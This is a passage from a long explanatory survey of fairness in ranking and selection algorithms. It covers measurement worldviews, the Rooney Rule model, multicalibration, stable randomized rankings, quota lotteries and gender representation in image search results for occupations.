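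Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities a decision-maker cares about, such as ability or perseverance, from the measurements that stand in for them, such as test scores or surveys. Nobody can observe the qualities directly, so any claim to fairness needs an assumption about how the two are related. They describe two:

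- *What you see is what you get*: the measurements reflect the qualities closely, so a measured gap between groups is real.
- *We're all equal*: the groups are alike in the qualities, so a measured gap is an artefact of how people were measured.

*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) states these two assumptions in terms of probability. If Y is the recorded outcome, Y′ the true outcome and G the group, the first assumption is Y′ = Y and the second is that Y′ is independent of G (Y′ ⊥ G). The paper uses the example of rearrest, where uneven policing can produce very different records for two groups that reoffend at the same rate.

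Each assumption supports a different kind of rule. If the measurements are accurate, a system that treats people with similar measurements alike will also treat people who are actually similar alike. If the groups are alike, requiring equal outcomes across groups keeps measurement errors from carrying over into decisions. Friedler and colleagues warn against requiring equal outcomes without assuming that the groups are alike. If the groups differ and the measurements only exaggerate the difference, equal outcomes give members of the stronger group worse decisions than less qualified people in the other group.

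The true share of good candidates in B may well lie between the share in the records and the share the site selects. If 40% of B's candidates are good, the records, at 30%, understate B by ten points, and a site that selects half of each group overstates it by ten.

"We're all equal" can also be a moral position. Someone may accept that a gap in test scores reflects a real gap in preparation, but blame bad schools and think that applicants shouldn't suffer for it. Parity then does reduce accuracy, but its defender thinks the loss is justified. A university might reasonably take this view if it wants to admit people by innate potential, and reject it if it wants students who are already accomplished.

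The factual version, at least, can be tested with evidence. Friedler and colleagues cite research that found verbal questions on the SAT, an American admissions test, function differently for African-American test-takers, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of their ability. A hiring site could check whether its own measures also function differently across groups.

### When a reserved place improves the list

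If evaluators undervalue a group, a fairness rule can raise the true quality of a list. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, worked out when this happens for the Rooney Rule, which the American National Football League adopted in 2002. It required teams hiring a head coach to interview at least one minority candidate. (The minimums that FA\*IR sets for each prefix of a ranking are a more elaborate version of the same idea.)

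In their model, a committee picks finalists from n majority candidates and αn minority candidates. Everyone's true potential comes from the same distribution, in which most people are ordinary and a few are outstanding:

P(potential ≥ t) = 1/t^(1+δ), for t ≥ 1

The smaller δ is, the further ahead the best candidates are. The committee judges majority candidates correctly but divides the potential of every minority candidate by a number β greater than 1. It then picks the candidates who seem best.

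The simplest case has two finalists and a bias so strong that the committee prefers every majority candidate to every minority candidate. Let z be the expected potential of the best majority candidate. For large n, the second-best majority candidate has an expected potential of z × δ/(1+δ), and the best minority candidate z × α^(1/(1+δ)). Reserving a place replaces the former with the latter, so it raises the expected quality of the list when

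α > (δ/(1+δ))^(1+δ)

With δ = 1, the right-hand side is 0.25. The finalists' combined potential rises from 1.5z to 1.6z if there are 36 minority candidates for every 100 majority ones, but falls to 1.4z if there are only 16.

With 36, the minority finalist is better than the person they replace only about 46% of the time. The rule still raises the average because the best people in this distribution are so far ahead that the gains from good swaps outweigh the losses from bad ones.

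The case for the rule is weaker when the bias is milder, because the committee's ranking is then right more often. For δ = 1 and 36 minority candidates per 100, Kleinberg and Raghavan's formula implies that the rule helps only if the committee undervalues minority candidates by a factor of more than about 4.8. If the groups are the same size, a factor of about 1.85 is enough. They also prove that if the rule helps with a given number of finalists, it also helps with one more.

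The model again relies on the "we're all equal" assumption that potential has the same distribution in both groups. Anyone who doubts this for a particular job has little reason to accept the thresholds. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) extends the analysis to people who belong to more than one undervalued group. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020) considers whether committees that hire repeatedly might become less biased as they see how good the minority candidates are.

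### Is relevance the same as deserving attention?

Rules that share out exposure in proportion to relevance treat relevance as a measure of how much attention someone deserves. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* points out that attention has a different value for different parties. An applicant wants to be seen by employers who are likely to hire them, while an employer wants to see qualified people who will stay. The paper then proposes five conditions that relevance scores should meet before anyone uses them to measure desert:

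- *Credibility*: more deserving items get higher scores.
- *Consistency*: the scores settle down as the training data grow.
- *Stability*: training the model again from a different random start gives roughly the same scores.
- *Comparability*: an item that is twice as deserving gets twice the score.
- *Availability*: every item has an unbiased score.

The researchers tested these properties with simulated users who clicked on ranked results. They trained a ranker on the clicks, corrected for position bias, and compared its scores with the true labels. They used two synthetic data sets and a set of Wikipedia articles, each with 50,000 items. The scores were credible, consistent and stable on all three, but they failed the tests for comparability and availability. The correlation between an item's score and its true relevance was only 0.09 in one synthetic set, 0.23 in the other and 0.27 for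 the Wikipedia articles.

The inferred scores were much more accurate when averaged over whole groups. In the Wikipedia data, the ratio between the two groups' average relevance was 1.04 by the true labels and 1.02 by the inferred scores. Replacing the true labels with the inferred scores therefore changed measures of group fairness only a little, though the differences were statistically significant in paired tests. On this evidence, clicks may be good enough for dividing exposure between groups in proportion to relevance, but not for dividing it between individuals in the way Biega and colleagues proposed.

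The test was also an easy one, because the simulated users had no prejudices and the researchers assumed that the true labels measured merit. Clicks from employers who avoid one group could mislead a site about group averages as well.

### When a site knows less about one group

Unbiased scores can still put a group at a disadvantage if they are less informative about its members. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) treats this kind of problem as a source of discrimination separate from implicit bias. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, by Rastogi and Joachims, illustrates it with a college that has 500 places and 12,000 applicants.

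The college has plenty of data on 10,000 majority applicants. Its model gives 1,000 of them a 0.9 chance of being qualified and the other 9,000 a 0.01 chance. The college has little data on the 2,000 minority applicants, and the model gives each a 0.1 chance. These probabilities are calibrated, and they imply that about 990 majority and 200 minority applicants are qualified. But staff who read applications in order of probability will fill all 500 places before they open one from a minority applicant.

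Rastogi and Joachims compare this with a lottery among the qualified applicants, in which each group would expect to place the same share of its qualified members. They require the same of a ranking. At every cut-off k, the top k should contain equal expected shares of each group's relevant candidates:

(expected relevant from A in the top k) / (expected relevant in A) = (expected relevant from B in the top k) / (expected relevant in B)

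The following figures, calculated from their example, show how many applications the staff would have to read to find 500 qualified people:

| Reading order | Applications read | Qualified majority applicants found | Qualified minority applicants found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by probability | 556 | 500 | 0 |
| In proportion to group size | 652 | 489 | 11 |
| Equal shares of the qualified | 1,302 | 416 | 84 |
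| Random order | 5,042 | 416 | 84 |

Reading applications in proportion to group size, a form of demographic parity, hardly helps the minority here because most of the minority applications that staff open come from unqualified students. The equal-shares rule gets the same result as a lottery with about a quarter of the reading. The rule takes extra staff time, but every admitted student is still qualified.

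To build such a ranking, the site sorts each group by probability, then fills each position with the next person from whichever group keeps the two shares closest together. In a smaller example, with four eligible people expected in each of two groups, the top candidate in the better-understood group has a probability of 0.9 and the top candidate in the other has 0.6. The method picks the candidate with 0.6 first, because that creates a smaller imbalance, and the candidate with 0.9 second. Its top four contain 3.0 eligible people on average, compared with 3.3 for sorting by probability and 3.2 for demographic parity. Rastogi and Joachims prove that the method is always close to the best ranking that is equally fair.

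A serious objection is that staff in the college example read 840 applications with a 0.1 chance and leave unread about 540 with a 0.9 chance. A strong majority applicant could fairly ask why. The reply is that 0.1 mostly reflects how little the college knows about the minority applicants, and it learns more by reading their files. Those files also become training data, so the model may distinguish better between minority applicants next year. But this reply assumes, as the paper does, that the probabilities are calibrated in each group and that reviewers always recognize a qualified applicant. If the site sent employers an unchecked list, the lower probabilities would mean more unsuitable candidates.

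### What sorting by a score gives up

Part of the measured loss in utility when rankings are made fairer is due to how rankers are built. Most rankers give each item a score and sort by it. *Scoring Is Not Enough* (Singh, Kash and Ohannessian, 2026) proves that some attainable combinations of utility and fairness are impossible for these rankers, even with unlimited data.

The reason is that an item's score doesn't depend on what else is in the list, but fairness does. Suppose all candidates are equally relevant, so that order doesn't affect utility, and a site wants groups A and B to have similar average exposure. The first three positions have exposures of 1.00, 0.63 and 0.50. If a search returns one candidate from A and two from B, putting A first leaves a gap of 0.43 in average exposure, while putting both Bs first leaves 0.32. With two from A and one from B, it is better to put the As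 first. A scorer that uses only relevance and group must rank the same group first every time, so it will produce the larger gap in one of these searches. It also can't produce the order B, A, B, which would cut the gap in the first search to 0.12.

Adding randomness to the scores doesn't solve the problem. The usual method is the *Plackett–Luce* model, which fills the list from the top and gives candidates with higher scores a better chance at each place. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost all learning methods based on probabilistic rankings use it. But some of the rankings it draws will put all of one group first when the reverse order would be fairer. A system that copied the model except in those cases would do better.

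Singh and his co-authors measured the loss on synthetic lists of eight items, with relevance from 1 to 5. They defined unfairness as the difference between the groups in exposure times relevance per item, totalled over many searches. The ranking with the highest utility scored 13.36 and had an unfairness of 0.45. Choosing the order of each list directly removed all the unfairness at a utility of 13.21, a loss of 1.1%. The best scorer with no unfairness managed only 11.75, a loss of 12%. (At two other settings the scorer slightly beats the supposedly optimal method, so that method's solutions weren't quite optimal and the true cost may be below 1.1%.)

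A loss as small as 1.1% is unsurprising here because the items in both groups had an average relevance of 3 (1, 3 and 5 in one group, 2 and 4 in the other), so equal treatment hardly conflicted with relevance. Similarly small losses are likely wherever the groups' averages are close, or where a fairer order only requires swapping people with nearly equal scores. They are much less likely where a rule has to move people above others who are far more relevant, as equal exposure did when the women in the six-applicant example were almost irrelevant.

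On real data, Singh and colleagues compared Plackett–Luce with methods that predict relevance first and then arrange each list. One of these, *beam search*, builds each list from the top down, keeping only the few most promising partial lists at each step. On lists of ten defendants from the COMPAS data, beam search did at least as well as Plackett–Luce on both utility and fairness, except at settings that gave fairness almost all the weight.

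This advantage depends on good predictions of relevance. The model for COMPAS explained 79% of the variation in the scores that stood in for relevance. On a set of film ratings, where a linear model explained only 9%, beam search did about as well as Plackett–Luce. Beam search outperformed Plackett–Luce when the researchers replaced the linear model with one that explained 11%. They could replace the model without changing the fairness step, whereas a Plackett–Luce ranker would have needed retraining.

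## Does treating people as group averages make results both less accurate and less fair?

Even a carefully arranged list depends on the scores behind it, and those scores are often coarse. A model that uses only a candidate's degree and years of experience gives the same score to everyone who matches on both. If the model is calibrated, that score is the average for all of them, so it doesn't distinguish an outstanding candidate from a poor one.

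In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) proved that, under certain conditions, for any coarse score there is a more detailed one that is both more accurate and better for the disadvantaged group. This challenges the view, which people sometimes hold, that coarse scores are fairer because a short formula is easy to check and dropping a test on which one group does badly seems likely to help that group.

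### One college, four ways to fill 60 places

In their model, every applicant has a set of features and belongs to either an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. Quality depends only on the features, so two people with the same features are equally good regardless of group. D is disadvantaged because a smaller share of its members have the features that go with high quality. Let μ(x, A) be the share of all applicants who have features x and belong to A, and define μ(x, D) the same way for D. The ratio μ(x, A)/μ(x, D) must be higher for features that correspond to higher quality.

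A simple score sorts applicants into *cells*. Each cell fixes some features and ignores the rest, and everyone in it gets the cell's average quality as their score. For example, one cell might contain everyone with a degree, whatever their experience or group. Formulas that leave out some variables work this way, as do decision trees, which sort people by a short series of yes-or-no questions. The college then admits people from the highest-scoring cell downwards. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call the average quality of the people admitted *efficiency* and the share of places that go to D *equity*.

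One of their examples is a college that stops reading admissions essays. Suppose 100 people apply from each group, and an applicant with a strong essay is worth 10 points to the college and one with a weak essay 6. In A, 60 applicants have strong essays, and in D only 30 do. The college has 60 places and breaks ties by lottery:

| Method | Average quality of those admitted | D's share of places |
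|---|---|---|
| Ignore the essays | 7.8 | 50% |
| Ignore the essays, use group labels | 8.4 | 0% |
| Admit D's strong essays first, then draw from everyone else | 8.7 | 71% |
| Read every essay | 10 | 33% |

Without the essays, all 200 applicants form a single cell with an average of 7.8, and D gets half the places. The third method takes D's 30 strong applicants out of that cell. They fill half the places, and a lottery among the other 170 applicants fills the rest. This raises both the average quality and D's share compared with ignoring the essays.

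The first theorem is that for every simple score that mixes people of different quality in at least one cell, there is another score that does at least as well on both efficiency and equity for any number of places, and better on both for some number of places.

The proof relies on finding people to move out of a cell. If a cell contains both groups, some of its best applicants belong to D and some of its worst belong to A, so the college can move those members of D ahead of the rest of the cell or those members of A behind it. An improvement is harder to find when every cell of mixed quality contains only one group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that some members of A must then score higher than members of D with exactly the same features. Reducing that gap makes the results both more accurate and fairer, although the college may have to move only a random fraction of those people.

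Even under the theorem, the most accurate ranking isn't necessarily the most equal one. Reading every essay lets the college admit the best students but cuts D's share of places from a half to a third. With 60 places, the college could restore D's half by breaking ties in its favour, admitting 30 strong applicants from each group. With 90 places, breaking ties wouldn't help, because only 30 of the 90 strong applicants are from D, while ignoring the essays would give D 45 places. So someone who cares only about D's share can still prefer ignoring the essays to reading them all, though the theorem implies that they should prefer a third method to either.

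Under that third method, a strong applicant from D is certain of a place, while a strong applicant from A has an 18% chance, the same as a weak applicant from D. This counts as an improvement because equity here means only D's share of places, with no upper limit, so a college that turned away everyone from A would score highest on equity. The method also needs group labels, which the law may forbid colleges to use. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out, though, that the groups could be defined by something colleges already consider, such as an applicant's region or schooling.

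### Why missing information makes group labels useful

The second row of the table illustrates their other theorem. A college that reads every essay gains nothing from knowing an applicant's group, but once it stops reading them, the group helps predict what the essay would have shown. Applicants from A average 8.4 and those from D average 7.2, so if the college cares only about quality, it will fill all 60 places from A.

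Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that this happens with any score that ignores group labels and puts people of different quality in the same cell. Splitting the cells by group makes the score more accurate and reduces D's share of places because, under their definition of disadvantage, the members of A in a mixed cell have higher average quality than the members of D.

They connect this to "ban the box" rules, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. A large field experiment by Agan and Starr found that racial gaps in callbacks grew after these rules took effect. One interpretation is that some employers who could no longer see applicants' records guessed at them from race.

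A group label can even be a better predictor than any single relevant fact. Suppose a job requires at least two of three skills. Members of A have a 90% chance of having each skill, and members of D have a 10% chance. The groups are the same size, and an employer who will hire half the applicants can learn only one thing about each applicant. If the employer tests for one of the skills and hires everyone who has it, 91% of the hires will be qualified. If the employer hires everyone from A instead, 97% will be qualified, but the few qualified members of D will have no chance of being hired.

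Both theorems require the strong form of disadvantage, in which D's share of applicants falls steadily as quality rises, so a lower average for D isn't enough. In one of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples, D's average quality is 0.174 and A's is 0.182, yet among people with the same value of the first feature, D's members have higher average quality, which is another case of Simpson's paradox. Adding group labels to a score based on that feature then helps D. The theorems also don't cover scores that add up weighted features, which are very common. Whether the theorems could be extended to such scores is an open question.

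Still, the argument about missing information doesn't depend on the details of the model. If an organization wants to stop its staff from judging people by their group, hiding other facts about those people can backfire.

### Equality that hides a subgroup

A site could meet every fairness target for men and women, and for older and younger people, and still treat older women badly. Suppose it has 100 candidates of each kind and shortlists half of them:

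| | Younger | Older | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Men | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

Selection rates are 50% for both sexes and both age groups, but an older woman is less than half as likely to be selected as an older man. Kearns and colleagues call this *fairness gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to produce a desired result. It can happen without anyone intending it, because training a model to equalize the totals doesn't require it to equalize the entries inside the table.

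Calibrated scores, such as 0.5 for everyone in group A and 0.3 for everyone in group B, can also hide differences within a group. Suppose 200 of B's 1,000 candidates hold a professional certificate, and 160 of them are relevant to the query. The site scores certificate holders 50 percentage points too low because it treats them as average members of B.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, describe how this can happen without any prejudice. If a bank expects few people in a poor community to repay a loan, it has little to gain from working out which ones would. It can give the whole community one low score, and the people there who would have repaid can't get a loan.

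To protect subgroups, Kearns and colleagues extend the criteria of equal selection rates and equal error rates to a large collection of them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues extend calibration instead because, like Hedden and Long, they think accurate predictions can have unequal error rates without being unfair. They give the example of a rainy city's mayor who complains that its sunny days were given a higher chance of rain than a drier city's sunny days, although nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny.

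### Multicalibration

A score is *multicalibrated* for a collection of groups if it is calibrated, within some tolerance, in every one of them at once. The groups may overlap. With x for a person's score, p* for their true probability and α for the tolerance, the requirement for each group S and each score v is roughly

| average of p* among members of S with x = v, minus v | ≤ α

The definition lets the score leave out a share α of each group, so that a few people with unusual scores can't distort the result.

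Ideally the collection would contain every possible group, but one possible group is the set of people who turn out to be relevant, so including every group would require perfect predictions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore include only groups that a computer can pick out with a reasonably simple rule, such as a combination of four attributes. These groups closely resemble the cells in a simple score. Under multicalibration, a site can average people together only when no rule in the collection separates those who do better from those who do worse.

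The procedure for achieving this is a series of corrections:

1. Give everyone a score of 0.5.
2. Pick a group from the collection and a narrow band of scores, and find the members of the group whose scores fall in that band. Skip them if there are too few.
3. Compare their average score with the share of them who turned out to be relevant.
4. If the difference is larger than the tolerance allows, shift all their scores by that difference, keeping them between 0 and 1.
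5. Continue until no group and band needs correcting.

On the hiring site, suppose the collection contains group A, group B and B's certificate holders. The starting score of 0.5 is already right for A. B needs three corrections:

| Correction | Certificate holders in B (200 people) | Rest of B (800 people) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1025 |
| Everyone in B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.0625 |
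| Certificate holders | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.0125 |
| Members of B still at 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.175 | 0 |

The error is how far each score is from the actual share of relevant people in its column. If an employer looks at the top 400 candidates ranked by the original group averages, all 400 are from A, and about 200 are relevant. With the corrected scores, the top 400 are the 200 certificate holders from B and 200 people from A, and about 260 are relevant. Treating the certificate holders as average members of B made the scores less accurate and left everyone in B out of the top 400.

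Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that each correction reduces the total squared error by at least a fixed amount. The total can't fall below zero, so the procedure must stop. The number of corrections is at most proportional to 1/(α⁴γ), where α is the tolerance and γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Halving the tolerance can therefore multiply the number of corrections by 16.

Unlike demographic parity, multicalibration also reduces accuracy little or not at all. A site can make any existing model's scores multicalibrated, and the average squared error will rise by less than 6α. This guarantee is useful only when α is small, because 6α exceeds 0.25 once α is above about 0.04, and giving everybody a score of 0.5 never produces an average squared error above 0.25. The proof also shows that large corrections to the model's scores make them more accurate.

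The amount of data needed grows with log(number of groups)/(α^5.5 × γ^1.5), so the number of groups matters little. A site that stores 50 yes-or-no facts about each candidate can define about 3.7 million groups by fixing the values of four, but the logarithm is still only about 15, compared with 0.7 for two groups. The tolerance, α, matters much more, since halving it takes about 45 times as much data.

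This is difficult partly because each correction changes which people fall in which band, so the procedure has to run new checks on the same data and could fit chance patterns in it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this with methods from differential privacy, which add noise so that no single record has much influence on the results.

Computing time is harder to keep down. In the worst case, finding a group that needs correcting is as hard as *agnostic learning*, the problem of finding a simple rule that fits noisy data, for which researchers know no generally fast method. (*MCGrad* (2025) is a more recent attempt to apply multicalibration to systems as large as those on the web.)

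Multicalibration seems to fit best in cases like Tay–Sachs disease, which is rare in most populations but much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. A genetics company shouldn't lower its estimates for Ashkenazi customers to equalize error rates, but it shouldn't base an estimate on ancestry alone either. Multicalibration requires it to look for differences among Ashkenazi customers and among everyone else.

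### Rankings that fit the evidence

Accurate scores for a group don't guarantee it a fair place in a ranking, because a person's position also depends on everyone else's score. Suppose that, of 300 candidates, 100 each have a one-in-three chance of being relevant, 100 are certain to be relevant and 100 are certain to be irrelevant. A model that scores the first group correctly but gives the other 200 candidates a score of 0.5 will put the first group in places 201 to 300 instead of 101 to 200, and checking only that group's scores won't reveal the mistake.

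Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Outcomes*, therefore define fairness for the ranking itself, using only records of who succeeded and who didn't. Group S *dominates* group T if, wherever you cut the list, the share of S above the cut is at least as large as the share of T. A ranking is *domination-compatible* if, for every pair of groups in the chosen collection, a group that dominates the other also has at least as high a success rate, within a tolerance.

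This test compares two groups at a time, so each pair can have a different justification. A stricter requirement, *evidence-consistency*, is that a single set of scores could have produced the whole ranking and matches the success rate of every group in the collection.

In one example, 100 people are split into two groups of 50, A and B. Everyone in B succeeds. In A, ten people have no chance and the other 40 have a 50% chance, so the group's success rate is 40%. The collection of groups also includes a mixed group, made up of the ten people from A with no chance and ten people from B, with a success rate of 50%. A ranking that puts the other 40 members of B first, the mixed group next and the rest of A last passes the pairwise test, because the three groups' success rates are in the right order. But no set of scores that matches all three success rates can produce this ranking, because the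 scores would have to average 0 for the ten people with no chance and 0.5 for the 40 people ranked below them.

Even an evidence-consistent ranking can place people above others who are more likely to succeed. Suppose everyone in S has an 80% chance of success and everyone else has 50%. A site could rank a random half of the others first, then S, then the other half, and justify this order with scores of 1, 0.8 and 0. The others would still average 0.5, so the scores would match the records for both groups. Yet the people ranked above S succeed less often than S does, and anyone with the records could check this. The test doesn't detect the problem because the people ranked above S weren't a group until the ranking was made.

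Dwork and colleagues close the loophole by also checking the groups that the ranking creates, which are the people at each rank and the members of each original group at that rank. The two requirements are then equivalent, apart from a factor of two in the tolerance. Sorting people by a multicalibrated score meets both, so a site can build such a ranking with the correction procedure above.

### Small errors and large changes in rank

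Sorting also makes a ranking sensitive to small errors. The order of the six software engineering applicants could reverse if each one's estimated relevance changed by at most 0.05. Retraining a model on a slightly different sample can easily shift its predictions that much.

Devic, Korolova and colleagues (2024), in *Stability and Multigroup Fairness in Ranking with Uncertain Predictions*, call a ranking method *stable* if small changes in the predictions only slightly change anyone's chance of getting each position. They prove that a method that always produces the same order from the same predictions can't be stable unless it ignores the predictions. If predictions that give one order gradually change into predictions that give another, the order has to switch at some point. The predictions just before and after the switch are almost identical, but someone's chance of getting a certain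 position jumps from 0 to 100%.

Adding randomness to the ranking avoids the jump. In an *uncertainty-aware* ranking, the site uses the predicted probabilities to simulate an outcome for each person, then sorts people by those outcomes and breaks ties at random. If two candidates have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the first ranks higher 55% of the time. If a retrained model swaps the two estimates, that chance drops to 45%. Sorting by the probabilities themselves would have taken it from 100% to zero. Devic and colleagues compare the method to the draft lottery in American basketball, which gives weaker teams a better chance of an early pick but doesn't treat last season's results as an exact measure of need.

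They prove that nobody's chance of any position changes by more than the total change in all the predictions, so the guarantee is much stronger for short lists. If the estimates for ten candidates are each off by 0.01, the total is 0.2, because each error counts once for "relevant" and once for "irrelevant". No one's chance of a given position is wrong by more than 20 percentage points. With 100 candidates and the same error in each estimate, the limit is 200 points, which guarantees nothing because a chance can't be wrong by more than 100 points.

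If the predictions treat similar people similarly, as individual fairness requires, stable rankings do too. Devic and colleagues' main result is that when the predictions are multicalibrated for a collection of groups, uncertainty-aware rankings satisfy a corresponding condition for those groups at every position in the list. As the collection divides people more finely, the rankings get closer to those the true probabilities would give.

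However, this method sometimes ranks weak candidates first. If two candidates have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the second gets the top place one time in ten, and the employer's expected DCG falls by about 3%. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, it falls by 1.3%. Devic and colleagues also study a compromise that gives up some stability for a more useful list.

### What the data can't show

All these methods refer to a person's true probability, which nobody can observe because an applicant either turns out to be relevant or doesn't. If half of a group is certain to succeed and half is certain to fail, but nothing in the data distinguishes them, the records look the same as if everyone had an even chance. Dwork and colleagues argue that treating 0.5 as each person's probability is then legitimate. More generally, they regard any multicalibrated score as a legitimate candidate for the true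 probability. Two such scores may differ for the same person, so multicalibration doesn't guarantee that an individual applicant's score is right.

The protection also covers only the groups in the collection. Dwork and colleagues think it would be wrong to rely on members of an oppressed group to ask for inclusion, since they may lack the power to do so or may have come to accept the prejudice against them. If the collection includes every group that a simple rule can define, nobody has to ask. But the rules can use only the facts on record. Some students at a poor school would excel in advanced courses, but if the school doesn't offer any, their files will look like their classmates'. The minority applicants in the college example from *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* also look alike on record, so recalculating their scores wouldn't separate them. The college would have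 to collect more information. Like equalized odds, multicalibration takes the recorded outcomes as given, so it can't correct for prejudice in them.

Dwork and colleagues suggest detecting thin evidence by comparing many rankings that all fit the records and checking how much a group's share of the top 10% varies between them. If the share varies a lot, the data don't reliably show how qualified the group is.

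Small groups have too few records for precise checks. Estimating a success rate to within five percentage points takes about 400 people, so checking ten score bands that precisely takes 4,000 people from the group. If the group makes up 1% of all candidates, the site needs 400,000 records. A site with fewer records can widen the tolerance or leave the group out, but either choice weakens the guarantee for small groups, which are already the easiest to overlook.

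### Who bears the cost of a quota

Rules that fix a group's share of a list also treat its members as interchangeable, which can burden particular people. *Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (García-Soriano and Bonchi, 2021) gives an example with four men and four women. Ranked by relevance, the men come first, second, fourth and fifth. A quota requires each sex to have at least half the places, rounded down, in the top three, the top four and so on. The ranking that meets the quota and stays closest to the original order leaves the top two men in place, but moves the man in fourth place down by one and the man in fifth place down by two.

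The men's places under this quota can't be better than first, second, fifth and seventh, so between them they must lose at least three places. García-Soriano and Bonchi spread the loss with a lottery over four rankings, each of which meets the quota. Each man then expects to lose 0.75 of a place, and the largest expected loss falls from two places to 0.75. (As printed, one of the four rankings seems to have its last two people in the wrong order, which would leave one man with an expected loss of 1.25. Swapping them gives the stated result.)

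The lottery is *maxmin-fair*, meaning that nobody's expected result can improve without worsening the expected result of someone who is no better off. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should be arranged to benefit the worst-off. García-Soriano and Bonchi prove that a computer can find such a lottery in a reasonable time, even though the number of possible rankings is enormous. The lottery uses relatively few rankings, so a university could publish them with their probabilities and hold the draw in public.

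For the searcher, the lottery in the example lowers DCG by about 1.4% compared with the best fixed list that meets the quota. It also sometimes puts the man with a relevance of 0.73 ahead of everyone, including a man with 0.97. The top man may reasonably object to a disadvantage he would not have faced under the fixed list. The example also counts every lost place equally, although falling from first to second loses a person far more attention than falling from seventh to eighth. The method accepts other ways of valuing positions, and a site that cares about exposure should use one of them.

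A deeper problem is that the method measures each man's loss against the original ranking. García-Soriano and Bonchi mention that quotas can remove bias from relevance scores. If the women's scores were too low, the man ranked fifth was never entitled to that place, and some of what the lottery shares among the men isn't a loss.

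## Should results about a group mirror the world or correct it?

Whether a quota takes a place from someone depends on which ranking you compare it with. Similarly, you can't say that a page of image results distorts a group without some idea of what an undistorted page would look like.

One proposal is that results about people should not reduce a group to its most common or most stereotyped member, and should still be accurate. The first requirement addresses the side effect of sorting seen in the "python" example. If searchers even slightly prefer pictures of men for "CEO", men will fill the first screen. The accuracy requirement rules out showing whatever mix looks fairest. Whether results can meet both requirements depends on what "accurate" means for a page of pictures.

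### What would an accurate page for "CEO" look like?

Vox's *Why it's so damn hard to make AI fair and unbiased* (2022) presents the problem as a choice between two designs. If 90% of CEOs are men, a search engine can return mostly pictures of men when someone searches for "CEO", or it can return a more balanced mix that doesn't match reality.

There are more than two options, because each idea of accuracy has its own *target distribution*, the group shares that the results page should match. *Fairness in Image Search* (Dash, 2023) cites US figures showing that women made up 11% of Google's top 100 pictures for "CEO", 27% of American chief executives, and 6% of chief executives in the S&P 500, an index of large companies.

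| What the page should match | Women per 100 pictures | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| All American chief executives | 27 | Makes the job look like a man's job, which may put women off it |
| S&P 500 chief executives | 6 | The same, and it ignores most people who hold the title |
| Pictures already online | About 11, if Google's results were typical | Repeats the choices of photographers and publishers |
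| An even split | 50 | Misstates who holds the job |
| What searchers pick | Depends on the searchers | Passes on any stereotypes they hold |

Google's page had 16 too few women by the first target and five too many by the second. The figures come from different years, but they differ mainly because the query "CEO" is ambiguous. It covers both the head of a ten-person firm and the head of a multinational, in any country.

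A page of results can have only one share of women, so meeting one of these targets means missing others. An even split conflicts with matching the workforce for the same reason that parity conflicts with accuracy in selection.

### What Google's pictures showed in 2013

In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) compared the share of women in image results with official US employment figures. They downloaded Google's top 100 pictures for 96 occupations in July 2013 and paid online workers to label the people in them. They kept 45 occupations after dropping those with too few usable pictures. For example, a search for "dishwasher" mostly returned machines, and many of the firefighters were dark silhouettes.

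Women were slightly underrepresented overall. In an occupation with equal numbers of men and women, Kay and colleagues would expect women in about 45% of the pictures (95% confidence interval 39% to 48%), though the odds ratio they report, 0.77, corresponds to about 44%. The pictures also seemed to exaggerate existing imbalances, so that mostly male jobs looked even more male. The evidence for this is weaker, because the result favouring a model with exaggeration over one without it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

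In mostly male jobs the two effects add up, while in mostly female jobs they roughly cancel out. But exaggeration can't explain every case. Dash mentions that women were 56% of American authors but only 25% of the people in the pictures.

Counting women also misses how the pictures portray them. Many of the pictures of female construction workers were sexualized caricatures of women who almost certainly didn't work in construction. Across occupations, raters found people more professional, competent and trustworthy when their sex matched the job's majority. Kay and colleagues couldn't tell whether the pictures were worse or the raters were reacting to their own expectations. Dash recounts that a journalist who searched for "CEO" in 2015 found that the first woman in the results was a Barbie doll, which an audit that only counted women might have scored as an improvement.

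In a third study, participants saw eight pictures for an occupation, in a mix the researchers had chosen, and picked one for an imaginary business presentation. They tended to pick people of the job's majority sex, even after the researchers allowed for how professional or attractive each picture looked. For a job that is 73% male, the estimates imply that the odds of picking a man's photo are about 1.5 times those for a comparable photo of a woman. Ranking pictures by how often people chose them would amplify this modest preference and fill the page with men.

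The last study tested whether pictures change beliefs. Participants estimated the share of women in various occupations, and their estimates were good, accounting for about 72% of the real variation. Two weeks later they saw a manipulated set of pictures and estimated again. Kay and colleagues report a shift of about 7%, meaning that the pictures had a weight of about 7% in the second estimate, not that estimates moved by seven percentage points. Going from all men to all women in the pictures would raise someone's estimate by about seven points, but going from 11% women to 27% would raise it by about one.

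That is a small effect, measured immediately after people saw a single page. *Cultivation theory*, originally an explanation of how television shapes viewers' beliefs, predicts that the effects of repeated exposure add up, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Did the search engines fix it?

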